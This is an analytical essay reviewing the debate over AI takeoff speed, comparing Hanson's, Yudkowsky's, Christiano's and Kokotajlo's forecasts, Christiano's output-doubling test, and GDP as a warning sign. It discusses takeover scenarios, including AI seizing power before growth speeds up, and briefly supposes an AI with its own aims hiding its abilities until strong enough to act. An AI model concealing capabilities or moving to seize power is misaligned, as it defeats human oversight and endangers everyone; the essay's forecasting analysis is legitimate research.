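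Hanson and Yudkowsky both chose their cases by their outcomes. Everything on Hanson's list sped up growth, and everything on Yudkowsky's changed the world completely, so neither list helps estimate how likely AI is to do the same. Hanson's list may still indicate what such an event would be like, which is mostly how he uses it.

Hanson replied that he had never tried to settle the matter with one projection and had spent years discussing the details. He thinks the main question is how well people have tested the concepts they use. Economists have applied economic concepts to many real economies, while "intelligence" and "self-improvement" have a much shorter record in forecasting growth.

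*Model combination and adjustment* (2013) recommends using several sets of past cases and speaking of "an outside view" instead of "the outside view". This works well when the sets lead to similar forecasts. For AI, the forecasts range from no change at all to a change like the origin of life, so a forecaster still has to decide which cases AI resembles, which requires some idea of how AI works.

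### Forecasting a bomb from economic trends

Liron Shapira, who shares Yudkowsky's fears, illustrates this point with a thought experiment in *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*. He imagines someone accidentally dropping a 100-megaton nuclear weapon on New York and asks whether it would cause human extinction. The explosion would take minutes, while past economic transitions took decades or longer, but nobody would call a forecast of the damage unrealistic for that reason. They would need to work out how much energy the bomb releases and what it would destroy before they knew whether the history of economic growth had any bearing on what came next.

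Shapira's example is a strong objection to using Hanson's decade-long transition as a minimum. If an AI could do what Yudkowsky fears, the pace of earlier transitions would not slow it down. But the example also makes Yudkowsky's scenario look better supported than it is. Physicists can predict a bomb's effects because they have tested bombs and understand the physics, but nobody has watched an AI redesign itself into something far beyond human ability.

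Hanson similarly complained in the comments that Shapira offered no other basis for estimating rates. Shapira answered that a program able to plan its way to almost any goal is probably quite simple, and asked why the path to one should be long. That is a reason to think such a program is possible, but it hardly helps estimate how quickly anyone will find it.

### Christiano's test for gradual change

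Paul Christiano's 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds* argued for gradual change and proposed a test for it. If change is gradual, world output will double over some four-year period that ends before the first one-year doubling begins. Doubling in four years takes growth of 19 per cent a year, more than five times the recent rate.

The gradual change Christiano expects would still be large and extremely fast, but unlike in foom, people would have several years' warning. According to Alexander, Christiano puts the chance of a sudden takeoff at about one in three.

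Christiano's main reason is commercial. Before anyone can build an incredibly powerful AI, someone can build a slightly worse one that would already be extremely valuable. If a company could raise enough money to train an AI that could take over the world, another could have raised half as much six months earlier to train a weaker one that would still transform the world. He applies the same reasoning to AI that improves AI, which he expects first to double the speed of AI research, then perhaps to double it again after six months and again after another three.

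In work for AI Impacts, Daniel Kokotajlo, who now leads the AI Futures Project, checked a general version of the test against past world output. For each doubling of output, he asked whether an earlier doubling had taken at most four times as long. He found only two exceptions, between 10,000 and 4000 BC and between 4000 and 3000 BC, so the Industrial Revolution passes the test. Both exceptions date from when farming was spreading, but they depend on De Long's unreliable ancient figures, so they are weak evidence of a sudden change.

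Smooth progress in AI could still fail the test. *A slow takeoff might still look fast* considers an economy in which AI can do anything people can, so total output is AI's output plus that of the rest of the economy. In the table, AI's output grows at a constant rate and the rest grows by 3 per cent a year.

| AI's output each year multiplies by | AI's output when the first one-year doubling starts, as a share of the rest | Rise in total output over the previous four years | Result |
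|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 194% | 3.1-fold | Passes |
| 3 | 97% | 2.2-fold | Passes |
| 4 | 49% | 1.7-fold | Fails |
| 10 | 12% | 1.3-fold | Fails |

If AI's output grows tenfold a year, AI makes up only about a ninth of the economy at the start of the first year in which the economy doubles, so total output gives little warning.

### Ordinary growth until people lose control

Yudkowsky and Christiano discussed the test in 2021. Yudkowsky expects world output to grow at about 5 per cent a year until an AI kills everyone, with growth never reaching 19 per cent. He thinks weaker versions will precede any transformative technology but may have very little effect. For example, a year before Bitcoin, no cryptocurrency with 95 per cent of its ideas handled 10 per cent as many transactions.

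He compares self-improving AI to a nuclear reactor, in which a tiny difference in design can decide whether a chain reaction dies out or grows. If each neutron leads to 0.999 new ones on average, a burst of 1,000 neutrons will have died out after 10,000 rounds, but if each leads to 1.001, the burst will have grown to about 22 million.

Alexander found the comparison between AI and a nuclear reactor confusing, because a reactor loses neutrons but an AI can keep the improvements it has made. It is better to ask, as Ord does, whether each improvement shortens or lengthens the wait for the next. Even if an AI passes the threshold where the waits start to shorten, it could still speed up slowly at first, so passing the threshold doesn't by itself make the change sudden.

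Yudkowsky's favourite example is the difference between chimpanzees and humans. The step from rhesus monkeys to chimpanzees and the step from chimpanzees to humans each roughly quadrupled the number of neurons, but only the second led to spaceships. That second step took about 7 million of the roughly 500 million years since complex animals appeared. Alexander calculates that the same fraction of AI's history since 1955 would be about one year.

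Christiano answers that evolution wasn't selecting for engineering ability, so an easy improvement could go unmade for a long time. AI companies want useful machines and would make such an improvement as soon as they could. This argument persuaded Alexander not to give the chimpanzee comparison much weight, but it doesn't rule out an improvement that is easy to make but hard to find.

Economic growth could also stay ordinary while AI improves, because of obstacles outside the laboratory. AI might be able to drive cars years before governments allow it to, and designing a vaccine faster doesn't help much if approval takes most of the time. An AI with its own aims might also hide its abilities until it was strong enough to act. These arguments don't require AI to improve suddenly, but they do require the obstacles to hold back nearly every profitable use at once, in every large country. That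 is less plausible than the obstacles delaying many uses.

### GDP as a warning sign

In *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, Kokotajlo (2020) argues that GDP is the wrong thing to watch even if AI improves gradually. He cares about the point of no return, when people lose most of their ability to reduce the danger from AI. Better AI would cause both that loss and faster growth, and either could come first. He compares forecasting AI from GDP to forecasting the use of fossil fuels from global temperature.

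Seizing power might take less than speeding up the whole economy, which means designing products, building factories and displacing established firms. An AI that cost a million dollars a day to run would be far too expensive to replace ordinary workers, but cheap for a political faction that used it as a secret strategist. Rival governments might also keep their best AI off the market. And if research moved fast enough, much better AI could exist before the factories for the previous generation had opened, so growth might go from 3 to 300 per cent without a period at 30 per cent in between.

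GDP also leaves out much of the value of free services and new goods, but on Kurzweil's figures that value is far too small to hide growth of 19 per cent a year.

Kokotajlo's historical example is European conquest. By 1700, Europeans directly ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies, and they dominated the oceans, but world economic growth didn't pick up much until about 1850. In the comments on *Against GDP as a metric*, a reader objected that growth around 1700 was already high by historical standards. Kokotajlo replied that he chose 1700 because growth first seemed to be taking off then, and that the point of no return had already passed by then.

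He warns readers not to rely heavily on the analogy, and it is open to Yudkowsky's complaint about convenient cases. The analogy does show that power can shift while output grows at its usual pace. But European expansion needed ships, forts and money, all of which people at the time could see.

### What would leave a trace

Christiano's answer to Kokotajlo is similar. He expects AI companies to release new products much faster than earlier industries did, so the economy would have time to speed up before the next, more dangerous generation of AI arrived. Kokotajlo found this helpful but wasn't persuaded.

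In his 2021 discussion with Yudkowsky, Christiano listed signs that should appear well before the end. He estimated that companies were then spending roughly $10 billion a year on AI research and $100 billion on hardware research. He expected spending to reach trillions, along with enormous company valuations, a huge expansion of chip factories and probably trillions in revenue. Yudkowsky said this sounded "pretty darn prohibited" by his own model. He also expected bureaucracy to stop such spending from adding much to GDP.

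Even a secret project would need someone to supply its chips, buildings and electricity, so investment, sales and energy use should give earlier warning than GDP. They would show the size of the effort, but not whether its owners could control the result.

Open Philanthropy offers a measure based more directly on what AI can do, the time between AI that can do 20 per cent of cognitive tasks and AI that can do all of them. Starting at 5 per cent would be too early, since a few isolated successes such as automated driving could reach that level, and starting at 50 per cent would risk being too late, since AI might already have transformed the economy. This measure leaves out the delay before firms adopt AI, but statisticians don't publish an official count of cognitive tasks as they do of output.

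### A dispute about history or about machines?

Fisher and Severini argue that disagreements like these are mostly about history and philosophy, not technology. They divide the debate into "transformationalists", who think AI will change society profoundly, and "skeptics". They say everyone has to take a position on whether intelligence can exist outside biology, how far ahead anyone can forecast, and how technology normally develops. They don't think science can settle any of these questions.

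On the third question, they describe three possible worlds. Progress stagnates if obstacles to innovation multiply faster than new ideas, stays steady if the two keep pace, and accelerates if ideas multiply faster. We can't tell from past figures which world we live in, partly because people tend to fit the curve they already favour. The forecaster Theodore Modis, a critic of Kurzweil, fitted an S-shaped curve to internet use in the early 2000s and expected it to level off at about 72 per cent. American use has since reached about 92 per cent.

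Fisher and Severini say transformationalists must show that technology will go on improving exponentially. That is more than they need to show, because in Trammell and Korinek's simplest model, machines that replace workers bring fast growth even if the machines never improve again. A more useful warning is that belief in transformative AI reinforces itself, because companies and governments that expect it race to build it first. Heavy investment is therefore partly evidence of what investors believe.

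The dispute also involves technical predictions that can be checked. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* (2023) reviewed those made in the original debate and put Hanson slightly ahead. Yudkowsky was right to dismiss Cyc, a project to give a computer common sense by typing in facts, and right that AI would come before computer copies of human brains. Hanson was right that AI designs would converge and that one project's improvements would easily help others, which makes it harder for a single AI to get far ahead of the rest.

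The same review favoured Hanson on computing power. Yudkowsky had guessed that a desktop computer from 1996 might be able to run a mind as clever as a person's, but the advances after 2012 needed far more computing power. Better algorithms have also contributed a great deal since then, so this verdict is less certain than the one on sharing.

### The evidence since 2023

AI sales favour Christiano's gradual view, because they reached $100 billion a year with no foom beforehand. If sales on that scale were nearly certain under the gradual view but had a one-in-three chance under the sudden view, someone who began undecided should now put the gradual view at about 75 per cent. The shift should be smaller if large sales were more likely than that under the sudden view, and Yudkowsky did say in 2021 that early AI might make a lot of money.

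AI's help with AI research also supports Christiano's view. Yudkowsky suggested that AI would be mediocre at improving itself for only a month, or even an hour, before becoming great at it. OpenAI's agents could do some research tasks in March 2026, and months later they still failed at many, so the mediocre stage has lasted longer than he suggested.

Yudkowsky predicted the speed of progress better than Christiano did. He gave AI a somewhat higher chance of winning the International Mathematical Olympiad within a few years, and the two bet on it. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. Alexander had said that a win should move people a little towards Yudkowsky's view, but this one came from quick progress by large companies, not from a single system suddenly getting far ahead of the rest.

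In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, Hanson used an outside view to estimate that human-level AI was at least a century away, and perhaps several. That timing is hard to defend now that AI has solved famous open problems in mathematics. His expectation that many organisations would share the gains has held up better, since several companies sell capable models.

Kokotajlo was right that GDP would be a poor guide to what AI could do, since AI's rapid progress has so far had no large effect on output. We have not yet been able to test whether power can shift before growth speeds up, or whether Christiano is right that world output will double over four years before it first doubles in one. If the first one-year doubling starts in 2035, his forecast requires growth to average 19 per cent a year for four years, starting no later than 2031.
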